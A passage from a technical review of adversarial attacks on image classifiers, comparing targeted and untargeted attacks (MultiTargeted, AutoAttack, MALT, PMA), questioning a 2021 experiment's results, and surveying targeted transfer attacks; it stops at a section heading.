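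Deep networks are not linear, so the proof does not cover them in general. Gowal and colleagues expected MultiTargeted to do well where a network is close to linear within the perturbation budget, which earlier studies had found to be typical of adversarially trained networks. They also drew examples with non-convex sets in which either method could beat the other.

### More restarts or more targets

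With 180 runs per image, a tester can start one untargeted attack from 180 random points, or use 20 runs for each of nine targets. Gowal and colleagues compared the first option with the second, called MultiTargeted, on adversarially trained networks, using 1,000 steps per run. The figures are robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack. In the last column, MultiTargeted uses nine times as much computation.

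| Network | Untargeted PGD, 180 starts | MultiTargeted, 20 starts per target | MultiTargeted, 180 starts per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, public network from the MadryLab group | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| MNIST, their own network of the same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| MNIST, their own smaller network | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |
| CIFAR-10, public MadryLab network | 44.51% | 44.05% | – |
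| CIFAR-10, public TRADES network | 53.70% | 53.07% | – |

MultiTargeted was stronger than untargeted PGD on both CIFAR-10 networks and on the small MNIST network, but weaker on the two larger MNIST networks. PGD was still stronger on the MadryLab MNIST network with ten times as many starts, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted. The comparison slightly favours PGD, because Gowal and colleagues tuned its settings for each network but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

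They attribute the split to differences in how linear the networks are. They measured each logit's gradient at a hundred random points around test images and checked how closely the gradients aligned with the same few directions. By this measure, the small MNIST network was more linear than the two larger ones, and the CIFAR-10 networks tended to be more linear than the MNIST ones.

On a less linear network, even the loss for the right target has local maxima where a search can stop short of an error, so each target needs many starts. Suppose that only 5% of starting points lead to an error, and that the vulnerable class is already the runner-up, so the untargeted attack always moves toward it. The chance that 180 untargeted starts all fail is about 0.01%. MultiTargeted uses 160 of its 180 starts on classes that cannot be reached, which leaves 20 for the vulnerable class, and the chance that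 all 20 fail is 36%.

Gowal and colleagues attacked four CIFAR-10 networks, varying the number of target classes, and found that untargeted PGD soon stopped improving as they added starts. MultiTargeted with one start per target beat untargeted PGD with hundreds of starts. On three of the four networks, it was clearly stronger even when it targeted only the two wrong classes with the highest logits.

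They also retested the feature denoising network from 2018 on ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. It looked more robust than the same architecture without the denoising blocks under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### A gap of almost five points

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reported the largest difference between untargeted and targeted attacks on a strong defence. Uesato and colleagues used unlabelled web images to improve adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their best network, with 106 layers, kept 63.65% accuracy under a 20-step untargeted sign attack, 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

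Of the last two attacks, MultiTargeted used more computation. Both took 200 steps per run, but PGD had 20 random starts in total, while MultiTargeted had 20 for each target, or 180. The extra computation is still unlikely to explain the gap. Uesato and colleagues also tried untargeted PGD with 1,000 starts of 100 steps, almost three times as many steps as MultiTargeted used, and found it slightly weaker than PGD with 20 longer runs. Gowal and colleagues included a network from this project among their four CIFAR-10 models, and MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on it with equal computation.

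Both attacks in this comparison used a difference of logits as the loss. The untargeted one compared the true class with the current runner-up, and the targeted one compared it with a fixed class, so they differ mainly in the choice of class. Uesato and colleagues plotted the loss around four images that only MultiTargeted had broken. The surfaces were fairly smooth, but PGD climbed away from the error when it started in a large part of the allowed region, which is the same failure as in the runner-up example. In some other cases the final loss varied from start to start, which they read as a sign of gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead the attack.

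The choice of test also changed which networks looked best. These four have the same architecture, and the last three also used unlabelled images:

| Training | Accuracy, 20-step untargeted attack | Accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no unlabelled images | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 unlabelled images | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 unlabelled images | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 unlabelled images | 58.04% | 48.99% |

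With 200,000 unlabelled images, the improvement over TRADES was 5.07 points under the weaker attack and 0.77 under MultiTargeted. With 500,000, an improvement of almost one point under the weaker attack became a loss of more than three under MultiTargeted. The two attacks also differ in length and number of starts, so these shifts measure the effect of a stronger test overall, not of targeting alone.

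### AutoAttack

In 2020, multi-target runs became part of a fixed test that needed no tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into one program, AutoAttack. An image counts as broken if any of the four makes the model misclassify it.

| Part | Goal | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
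| APGD-CE | Untargeted | Gradient steps on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD-T | Nine targets | Gradient steps on a targeted ratio of logits | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB-T | Nine targets | Search for the smallest perturbation | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | Random changes, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

Eighteen of the 20 runs therefore have a target, although the test as a whole measures untargeted robustness.

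Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. As defensive distillation had shown, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero when a network's logits are very large. The margin loss keeps its gradient, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, divides the margin by another difference of logits:

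DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If all the logits double, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, and the loss does not change. For a target t, the loss becomes:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The new loss still has the runner-up problem. At the origin in the example, C has the third-largest logit. Raising that logit shrinks the denominator and makes the untargeted DLR loss more negative, so the attack would lower v and move away from C, the only class it could reach.

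On one CIFAR-10 defence, changing the loss reduced accuracy far more than adding targets, which accounted for only about three points. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy. Untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and five random starts left 44.50%, and the version with nine targets left 41.16%. The network's cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

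### Targeted and untargeted versions compared

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of two of the attacks on dozens of published defences before choosing the targeted ones. The untargeted versions used five random starts, and the targeted versions used one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Outside MNIST, targeted Auto-PGD with DLR gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, and targeted FAB did so on 29 of 32.

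The comparison was uneven, with nine runs against five, but the imbalance was the same for both attacks, and their gaps differed greatly in size. On the 32 models tested with both, the median gap was about 2.4 points for Auto-PGD and 0.3 for FAB, and the largest was 12.5 points for Auto-PGD and 4.7 for FAB.

How untargeted FAB picks a class probably explains this. Like DeepFool, it estimates the distance to every wrong class's boundary at each step, whereas Auto-PGD with DLR follows the largest wrong logit. In the runner-up example, the estimated distance is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B and 1/4 = 0.25 for C, so an attack that uses distance would choose C immediately. An untargeted attack that chooses its direction well loses little by having no fixed target. However, untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version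 needs only the boundary between the true class and the target.

MNIST was again the exception. Targeted Auto-PGD was weaker than the untargeted version on six of nine models, and targeted FAB was weaker on eight. In some of these cases, several starts on one loss were probably more effective than one start on each of nine targeted losses, as Gowal and colleagues found on the MadryLab network, one of the nine models.

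Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions anyway, because Square Attack did better than either on MNIST. Square Attack, which is untargeted and uses no gradients, left the MadryLab network with 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for targeted Auto-PGD. According to the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, an attack without gradients should almost never beat one that uses them, and when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The result on MNIST therefore seems to be due more to misleading gradients than to whether the attack is targeted.

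Croce and Hein also kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted, partly because it worked best against defences that randomize their output. On the 49 defences without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best one, while untargeted cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

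### Which nine targets?

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The same rule led the margin attack to choose a poor target in the runner-up example, but AutoAttack tries nine targets instead of one.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) proposed a better ranking in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*. MALT ranks the candidate classes by DeepFool's estimate of the distance to each class's boundary, which is the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient. MALT computes this estimate once, on the clean image, rather than at every step as DeepFool does. It does this for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine with the smallest estimates.

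The ranking helps only if the gradients at the clean image remain roughly accurate some distance from it. Melamed and colleagues proved that they do for a two-layer network whose training data lies in a low-dimensional subspace. On real CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers, they found that a linear approximation closely matched the logits along the path from the clean image to an adversarial example.

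On four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus a few more. For two of the extra ImageNet images, the classes that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack had never tried them. The extra images lowered accuracy by at most 0.07 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.02 to 0.06 points on ImageNet, which is one to three images out of 5,000. For these models, trying only the classes with the nine highest logits was almost always enough.

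MALT's larger benefit is speed. It uses about 1,900 forward and backward passes through the network per image, while AutoAttack uses up to 9,727, and it ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. Most of the reduction comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other three parts, since AutoAttack's targeted Auto-PGD runs alone use 1,800 passes. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 gave exactly the same accuracy on the model tested.

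### Newer untargeted losses

If a poor choice of direction is what holds untargeted attacks back, a better loss might make the extra targets unnecessary. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, came close to this with the probability margin attack, or PMA. Its loss is the margin between probabilities instead of logits, p_max − p_y, where p_max is the probability of the most likely wrong class. The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum:

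∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first term is the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, and the second is the gradient of cross-entropy aimed at the runner-up. While the true class has a clear lead, raising any wrong logit increases the loss. As the runner-up catches up, raising the other wrong logits has less effect on the loss, and the search concentrates on the runner-up. In the runner-up example, a search with this loss increases v as well as u at the origin, so it finds C.

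PMA takes 100 steps from a single start. The first 25 only lower the true class's probability, and the other 75 use the full loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues tested it on 29 of the most robust public models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The models' accuracy under PMA was never more than 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack. On three CIFAR-10 models, PMA matched or beat AutoAttack while taking about 3% as long. Splitting the 100 steps among five starts made PMA weaker on all six models where they tried it.

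When Xie, Zheng and colleagues added targeted Auto-PGD with nine targets to PMA, it found errors that PMA had missed, and accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 models fell by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points. The combination, PMA+, lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time.

This leaves open whether multi-target attacks are better with the same number of steps, because the nine targets added 900 steps to PMA's 100. On the model where the nine targets helped most, they lowered accuracy by 0.52 points, but one extra untargeted run of 100 steps with a different loss lowered it by 0.47. On the other nine models, the nine targets lowered accuracy by up to 0.23 points and the extra run by at most 0.08. Xie, Zheng and colleagues report no score for the nine-target attack alone.

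The results for MALT allow a rough comparison, because both papers tested the same four CIFAR-100 models:

| CIFAR-100 model | PMA, one untargeted run | MALT, nine targets | PMA+, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 (Wang et al.) | 38.92% | 38.79% | 38.77% |
| WRN-70-16 (Wang et al.) | 42.83% | 42.66% | 42.63% |
| WRN-28-10 (Cui et al.) | 39.39% | 39.18% | 39.17% |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal et al.) | 37.20% | 36.81% | 36.85% |

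MALT, with nine well-chosen targets, lowers accuracy by 0.13 to 0.39 points more than a single run of PMA, but it needs more than nine times as many passes through the network. Against strong models, the advantage of using targets has shrunk from almost five points in 2019 to a fraction of a point, mostly because untargeted attacks improved.

Running time matters more when the test set is large. Xie, Zheng and colleagues ran PMA on a million web images and estimated that AutoAttack would have taken several months. On a sample of 10,000, AutoAttack left the accuracies of five ImageNet models 0.1 to 0.8 points lower than PMA did. Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy left them 3.5 to 12.8 points higher than AutoAttack did.

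Work on attacks that see only a model's output scores also suggests that a good untargeted loss provides some of the benefit of a target. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, took untargeted attacks that only lower the true class's score and, early in each attack, switched them to targeting whichever wrong class was leading. On ImageNet classifiers, this raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 percentage points. It did not help attacks that already used a margin loss, which follows the leading wrong class anyway. Committing to the leading wrong class failed in the runner-up example, but it evidently works better than only lowering the true class's score.

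### The standard test in 2026

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks defences by robust accuracy, still uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard for benchmarking robustness, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) says RobustBench is built around it. AutoAttack's mix of targeted and untargeted attacks has not changed since 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four parts, including an untargeted cross-entropy attack and targeted versions of the DLR and FAB attacks.

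Some researchers run a version of the test that needs less compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports CIFAR results from a quarter of the images, with 40 steps per run instead of 100 and without FAB, which it found much less effective than the other parts. Its accuracies were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard, while MALT and PMA+ lowered accuracy by less than that. For a defence near the top of the ranking, cutting the number of steps can therefore change the measured accuracy more than changing how the test chooses its targets.

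AutoAttack is no longer the strongest test for a given amount of computation. Scionis and colleagues assembled groups of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, choosing each group to suit a fixed number of queries to the model. At every query budget they tried, these groups matched or beat AutoAttack on most models, and their lead generally grew with the budget.

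## The 2021 experiment that set the two claims against each other

By 2021, the standard test of defences consisted mostly of targeted runs. That year, Lindqvist ran both kinds of attack on the same small classifiers and concluded that targeted attacks are "much weaker than untargeted attacks". Lindqvist made this comparison to decide which kind of attack to use in the remaining experiments on a new defence, Target Training.

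Target Training gives a classifier two output classes for every real one. Each training image appears twice, once with its normal label and once with a spare label that means the same thing, and a final layer adds the two probabilities when the classifier is in use. An attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that gives it a different label should stop at the spare label, which still counts as the right answer.

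### The comparison

Lindqvist compared the attacks on ordinary convolutional networks without the defence. The networks classified 84.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of clean MNIST images correctly. The target in each targeted run was a wrong label chosen at random.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack came from CleverHans, and the other attacks came from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Both are public software libraries. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 1,000 iterations with "9 steps", which probably means the nine rounds of binary search that Carlini (2016) set as the default in *l2_attack.py*, the original code for the attack. PGD took 7 steps within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method had a budget of 0.3.

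These are the accuracies under attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, untargeted | MNIST, random target | MNIST, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 72.7% | 23.6% | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| PGD | 44.9% | 10.9% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 46.4% | 17.6% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

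The untargeted attack is stronger in every row. Lindqvist took this as support for Kurakin and colleagues and as evidence against Carlini and Wagner.

Even a flawless version of this experiment could not have decided between the two papers. It measured accuracy, which counts errors of any kind, whereas the 2017 contest scored targeted attacks by how often they produced the requested label. Carlini and Wagner's claim was about which goal is stricter, so accuracy figures could not disprove it.

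### The targeted Carlini-Wagner runs failed

If accuracy is 84.0% after the attack, the classifier can have given the target label to at most 16% of the images, and it already mislabelled 15.7% before the attack. On MNIST, the limit is 1.7%.

The attack has no perturbation budget, so it should not fail on hard targets. Carlini and Wagner reached every random target on a CIFAR-10 network of similar size that had 80% clean accuracy. The same result here would have reduced accuracy to 0%. Kurakin and colleagues, whose side Lindqvist took, also write that a targeted iterative attack with full access to the model almost always reaches its target if it runs for enough steps.

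Even more strangely, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.7% in the run with κ = 40, a setting that requires the attack to cause more confident errors. That is a net gain of about 140 correct answers on the 10,000 test images.

The untargeted runs, by contrast, probably worked almost perfectly, even though they left 8.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to the documentation in CleverHans' *attacks module*, an attack that receives no labels uses the model's prediction as the label to avoid. If that prediction is already wrong, changing it can produce the right answer. An attack that changed every prediction could therefore leave an accuracy of up to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on MNIST. The reported accuracies, 8.5% and 0.8%, are below those limits.

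An earlier version of the defence paper, *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, supports this reading. Lindqvist (2020) ran the untargeted attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with the same clean accuracy. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 8.8% after 1,000 iterations and 8.9% after 100,000. If the attack had failed on the remaining images because it stopped too early, running 100 times as many iterations should have lowered the accuracy.

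### Possible causes

A lack of iterations cannot explain why the targeted runs failed. Carlini and Wagner found that 1,000 iterations brought their search to 95% of the optimum in 92% of cases. Even when Rony and colleagues ran a version with only 100 steps, it reached most MNIST targets.

Wrongly scaled images are also an unlikely cause. CleverHans assumes by default that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and images on another scale would disrupt the attack. But the untargeted runs worked with the same library and classifiers.

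If the Carlini-Wagner attack returned the original images when its searches failed, accuracy would stay near its clean level, as it did. The attack's documentation does not specify what it returns after a failure. Returning the originals would not explain why almost every search failed, however, and it could not raise accuracy to 85.7%.

A mistake in passing the labels fits better. In CleverHans, the attack pushes the classifier away from a label passed as `y` and toward one passed as `y_target`. If the random wrong labels were passed as `y`, then for a photograph of a dog with the random label "ship", the attack would try to get any output except "ship". The classifier already outputs "dog", so with κ = 0 the attack would not need to change the image.

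The same mistake could raise accuracy. The model would already predict the random label for about one in nine of the misclassified CIFAR-10 images, or 1.7% of the test set. Pushing these images away from that label could correct some of them and raise accuracy to at most 86.0%. The reported 85.7% is within that limit, but reaching it would require the attack to correct about 80% of these images, and the untargeted runs suggest a rate nearer half. The mistake also does not explain why accuracy fell slightly with κ = 0, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on MNIST.

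Two other mistakes with the labels can be ruled out more firmly. If Lindqvist had passed no labels, the attack would have been untargeted and accuracy would have dropped to about 8.5%. Using the true labels as targets would have corrected the classifier's mistakes and pushed accuracy towards 100%. Passing the targets as `y` is the best available explanation, but it remains a conjecture without the code that Lindqvist ran.

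It cannot account for the targeted PGD result on CIFAR-10, because avoiding a random wrong label would not have cut accuracy to 44.9%. Some of the gap between 44.9% and the untargeted 10.9% may be real, since taking only seven steps handicaps a targeted attack more than an untargeted one. But 44.9% looks high. When Carlini and Wagner ran the iterative sign attack on their CIFAR-10 network, it reached every random target, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.014, less than half the 0.031 that a budget of 8/255 allows.

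Pixel scaling may be a cause. Lindqvist gives the PGD budget on CIFAR-10 as 8, with steps of 2, but the budget of the fast gradient sign method as 0.3, which makes sense only for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the experiment passed 8 to ART unconverted for images on that scale, every step could push pixel values all the way to their minimum or maximum, which is a poor way to search for a particular label. The paper does not describe the conversion, so this too is a conjecture.

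Another result casts doubt on the PGD runs. After adversarial training, Lindqvist's small CIFAR-10 network kept 76.2% accuracy under PGD, barely less than its 76.9% on clean images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the source of Lindqvist's PGD settings, reported 50.0% for a much larger network under seven steps of PGD.

### An undefended classifier that looked robust

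The MNIST results are suspect even for untargeted attacks. An undefended network should not keep 90.7% accuracy when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.3. These are the published accuracies at that budget:

| MNIST classifier | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended (Mądry and colleagues) | 6.4% | – |
| Undefended (Lindqvist, 2020) | 10.0% | 79.7% |
| Undefended (Lindqvist, 2021) | 90.7% | 90.7% |
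| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 95.6% | 93.2% |

According to the 2021 figures, a network with no defence is nearly as robust to PGD as one that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist it. The undefended networks have similar designs, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, and their clean accuracies differ by at most 0.1 points.

The two Lindqvist papers describe the same MNIST architecture and report the same clean accuracy, but they used different libraries for the fast gradient sign method. Accuracy under the attack was 10.0% with CleverHans in 2020 and 90.7% with ART in 2021. The way ART was set up or connected to the classifier probably disabled the attack on most images.

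PGD's forty small steps should also do at least as much damage as one large step. Lindqvist cited this rule, from the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, as a sign that Target Training was working correctly, because PGD hurt the defended classifier more than single-step attacks did. The 2020 result for the undefended MNIST classifier breaks the rule, because PGD left accuracy 70 points higher than the single-step attack did. In 2021, the two attacks left the same accuracy to a tenth of a point, 90.7% without a target and 96.4% with one.

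Gradients that round to zero would produce such a tie, because sign attacks would leave the pixels unchanged no matter how many steps they took. Defensive distillation caused the same problem. The fast gradient method in CleverHans avoids it by default because it computes its loss from the logits. Lindqvist's classifiers end in a softmax layer, and if ART computed the loss from that layer's output, both attacks would have left the most confidently classified images unchanged.

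The starting point may also have mattered. Lindqvist started PGD from the original image in 2021, whereas the 2020 paper describes PGD as starting from a random point, which could move the image to where the gradient is usable. That would fit the lower accuracy under PGD in 2020, but neither paper tests the gradients, so the explanation is unproven.

When the search works, adding a target does not necessarily weaken this kind of test. Mądry and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on their adversarially trained MNIST network, using 40 steps from one starting point. The network's accuracy was 93.2% under the untargeted attack and 92.7% under the targeted one.

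### What the result meant for the defence

The 2020 paper excluded targeted attacks from its threat model, and Lindqvist named them there as one kind of attack that could defeat Target Training. This is because an untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog may stop at the spare "dog" label, but an attack aimed at "ship" would not stop there.

In 2021, Lindqvist allowed the attacker to use targeted attacks but ran only untargeted ones in the main experiments, citing the comparison above. An appendix reports that the defended CIFAR-10 classifier kept 82.8% accuracy under the targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The undefended classifier kept 84.0% under the same attack, so the result is not evidence of robustness. A targeted attack that worked might have exposed the weakness acknowledged in the earlier paper.

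Untargeted PGD reduced the defended CIFAR-10 classifier to 7.1% accuracy, lower than the 10.9% of the undefended one. Lindqvist blamed the network's small size and also tried an attack adapted to the defence. This attack computed its perturbations on a copy of the classifier without the final layer that merges the labels. Accuracy under that version of PGD was 76.3%.

An attack adapted to a defence should be at least as strong as an ordinary one, but this one was far weaker. Removing the final layer makes the spare labels look like separate classes, so they can divert the attack. The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack shows the same pattern, leaving 84.2% accuracy without the layer and 21.3% with it. The defence therefore seems to depend on the attacker treating a harmless change of label as a success.

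### Two meanings of "worst case"

Lindqvist also changed the claim that the experiment was meant to test. The contest's worst score concerns the hardest defence, but Lindqvist's phrase "even worst-case ones" presents it as a result about the hardest target class. The paper also credits the best-case, average-case and worst-case ways of choosing a target to Kurakin and colleagues as well as to Carlini and Wagner, although only Carlini and Wagner used them.

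The confusion probably arose because Kurakin and colleagues use the phrase "worst case score of targeted attack" just before the disputed words, and that phrase is easy to misread as the score of a worst-case targeted attack.

The word "even" makes the misreading worse by implying that worst-case targeted attacks are the strongest kind, so that their weakness would be surprising. In Carlini and Wagner's sense, these attacks have the hardest goal, so a low success rate is unsurprising. Lindqvist's own experiment used random targets and one undefended classifier per dataset, so it tested neither the hardest target class nor the hardest defence.

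## Attacks without access to the model, 2018 to 2026

Lindqvist's attacks had full access to the classifiers, but Kurakin and colleagues wrote about attacks with none. Even the targeted images made by TSAIL, which won the 2017 contest, seldom produced their target label on a model the team had not attacked. This could be because target labels are inherently hard to transfer between models, or because attackers in 2017 were using the wrong methods. Later experiments support both explanations, but the methods mattered more than most researchers had assumed.

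### Too few steps

Zhao, Liu and Larson argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that targeted transfer had looked almost impossible because researchers stopped their attacks too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. Researchers had copied this habit from untargeted attacks, where it does little harm. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 attacks that work without access to the model. Untargeted momentum attacks did best with 10 steps and got worse with more. Most other untargeted transfer attacks stopped improving at about 50, while targeted attacks kept improving for hundreds of steps.

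Zhao and colleagues used the 1,000 development images from the 2017 contest, their assigned targets, and the largest perturbation the contest allowed, 16 out of 255. They combined momentum with two techniques that Sharma and colleagues had used in 2018, smoothing the gradient across neighbouring pixels and randomly resizing the image at each step. Random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer. Momentum or smoothing alone made little difference, which helps explain why TSAIL's momentum method transferred well in untargeted attacks but badly in targeted ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that momentum steadies the direction of the attack without pointing it more accurately at the target class, whereas random resizing keeps the attack from depending on features specific to one model.

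### A loss that keeps pushing

They also changed the loss. A targeted attack usually minimizes the cross-entropy −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the target. By the formula given earlier, the derivative of this loss with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which approaches zero as the attacked model becomes sure of the target. Zhao and colleagues used the target's logit itself:

loss = −z_t

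Its derivative with respect to z_t is always −1, so the attack keeps raising the logit long after the first model has accepted the target label. These are the target hit rates on the second model:

| Attacked model → second model | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
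| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

In the first row, the extra steps alone add about 16 points and the logit loss alone adds about 2, but together they add almost 46. An attacker who tried the logit loss for only 20 steps would have seen little reason to keep it. The first row does not represent every source model, since images made on VGG-16 or Inception v3 (the last two rows) still rarely caused another model to predict the target label.

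Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the logit loss to the fading gradient of cross-entropy, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Like the 2016 attacks, their attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, and the momentum method rescales each gradient before accumulating it. Fading therefore matters only if a long run brings p_t close enough to 1 for rounding to distort the result.

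The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions. Suppose an attack on the husky photograph has raised the probability of "airplane" to 0.999, leaving 0.0009 for husky and 0.0001 for malamute. The cross-entropy gradient is −0.001 for the airplane logit, +0.0009 for husky and +0.0001 for malamute. Rescaled, these are −1, +0.9 and +0.1, so the attack puts nearly as much weight on lowering the husky logit as on raising the airplane logit. The logit loss has gradients of −1, 0 and 0, so it only raises the airplane logit.

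An earlier version of *On Success and Simplicity* gives some evidence that the direction matters. With ResNet-50 as the attacked model, the Carlini-Wagner margin loss did about 20% worse on average than the logit loss, although its gradient does not fade while it is active. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it needlessly suppresses other classes. The test does not isolate the effect of direction, because the margin loss's gradient becomes zero once the target's lead reaches κ.

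### Generators, features and altered source models

Before this work, the best targeted transfer came from methods that trained additional models for each target class. One of them, TTP, trains a generator network to turn any photograph into an adversarial image for one class. The generator learns from many images of that class, so it needs far more data and computation than an attack on a single photograph. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the logit loss on ten target classes, attacking either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets together:

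| Budget (out of 255) | Attacked models | TTP, hit rate on DenseNet-121 | Logit loss, hit rate on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | One | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16 | Four | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 8 | One | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8 | Four | 63.2% | 92.6% |

The generator did better only against one of the attacked models, and only with the larger perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues think the generator relies on drawing visible patterns of the target class, and that a small budget leaves too little room for them.

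*Feature distribution* attacks instead train small classifiers to predict from a network's intermediate layers whether an image belongs to the target class, then change the photograph until these classifiers place it in that class. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which introduced the method, reports how many of the images that the attacked model classified as the target were also classified that way by the second model. This separates failures of transfer from failures of the original search. Zhao and colleagues tested a later version that started from random noise and had no limit on the perturbation. It hit the target on 65.8% of images when moving from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss. Because the perturbation had no limit, these rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks work on photographs that must still look unchanged.

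Features can also help without any additional training. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) makes the features of a whole attacked image resemble those of a part of it, and reports an average gain of 6% over a rival technique. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) further adjusts a finished adversarial image using the attacked network's intermediate features, and averages the images produced along the way. When images were transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the hit rate of a cross-entropy attack from 11.3% to 50.3%. For the same pair, Zhao and colleagues had measured 10.9% with cross-entropy and 38.7% with the logit loss, so the adjusted cross-entropy attack probably does better there than the logit loss alone, despite cross-entropy's fading gradient.

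Other methods alter the model the attacker uses to make the images. The Bayesian attack, for example, fine-tunes that model and attacks many copies with slightly different weights, so that the perturbation cannot rely on one exact set of weights. It was the best targeted transfer attack in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who write that such methods "dramatically narrow the gap" between targeted and untargeted attacks.

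In those tests, Zheng and colleagues made all the images on ResNet-50 and averaged the success rates over 17 ImageNet models, including ResNet-50 itself. The targeted attacks had considerable advantages, however. They could change each pixel by twice as much as the untargeted ones, and they used the logit loss and generally more steps. Even so, most methods that worked well without a target could not reliably produce a chosen label. This narrower gap would presumably be wider if both kinds of attack had equal budgets.

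### How much of the gap is left

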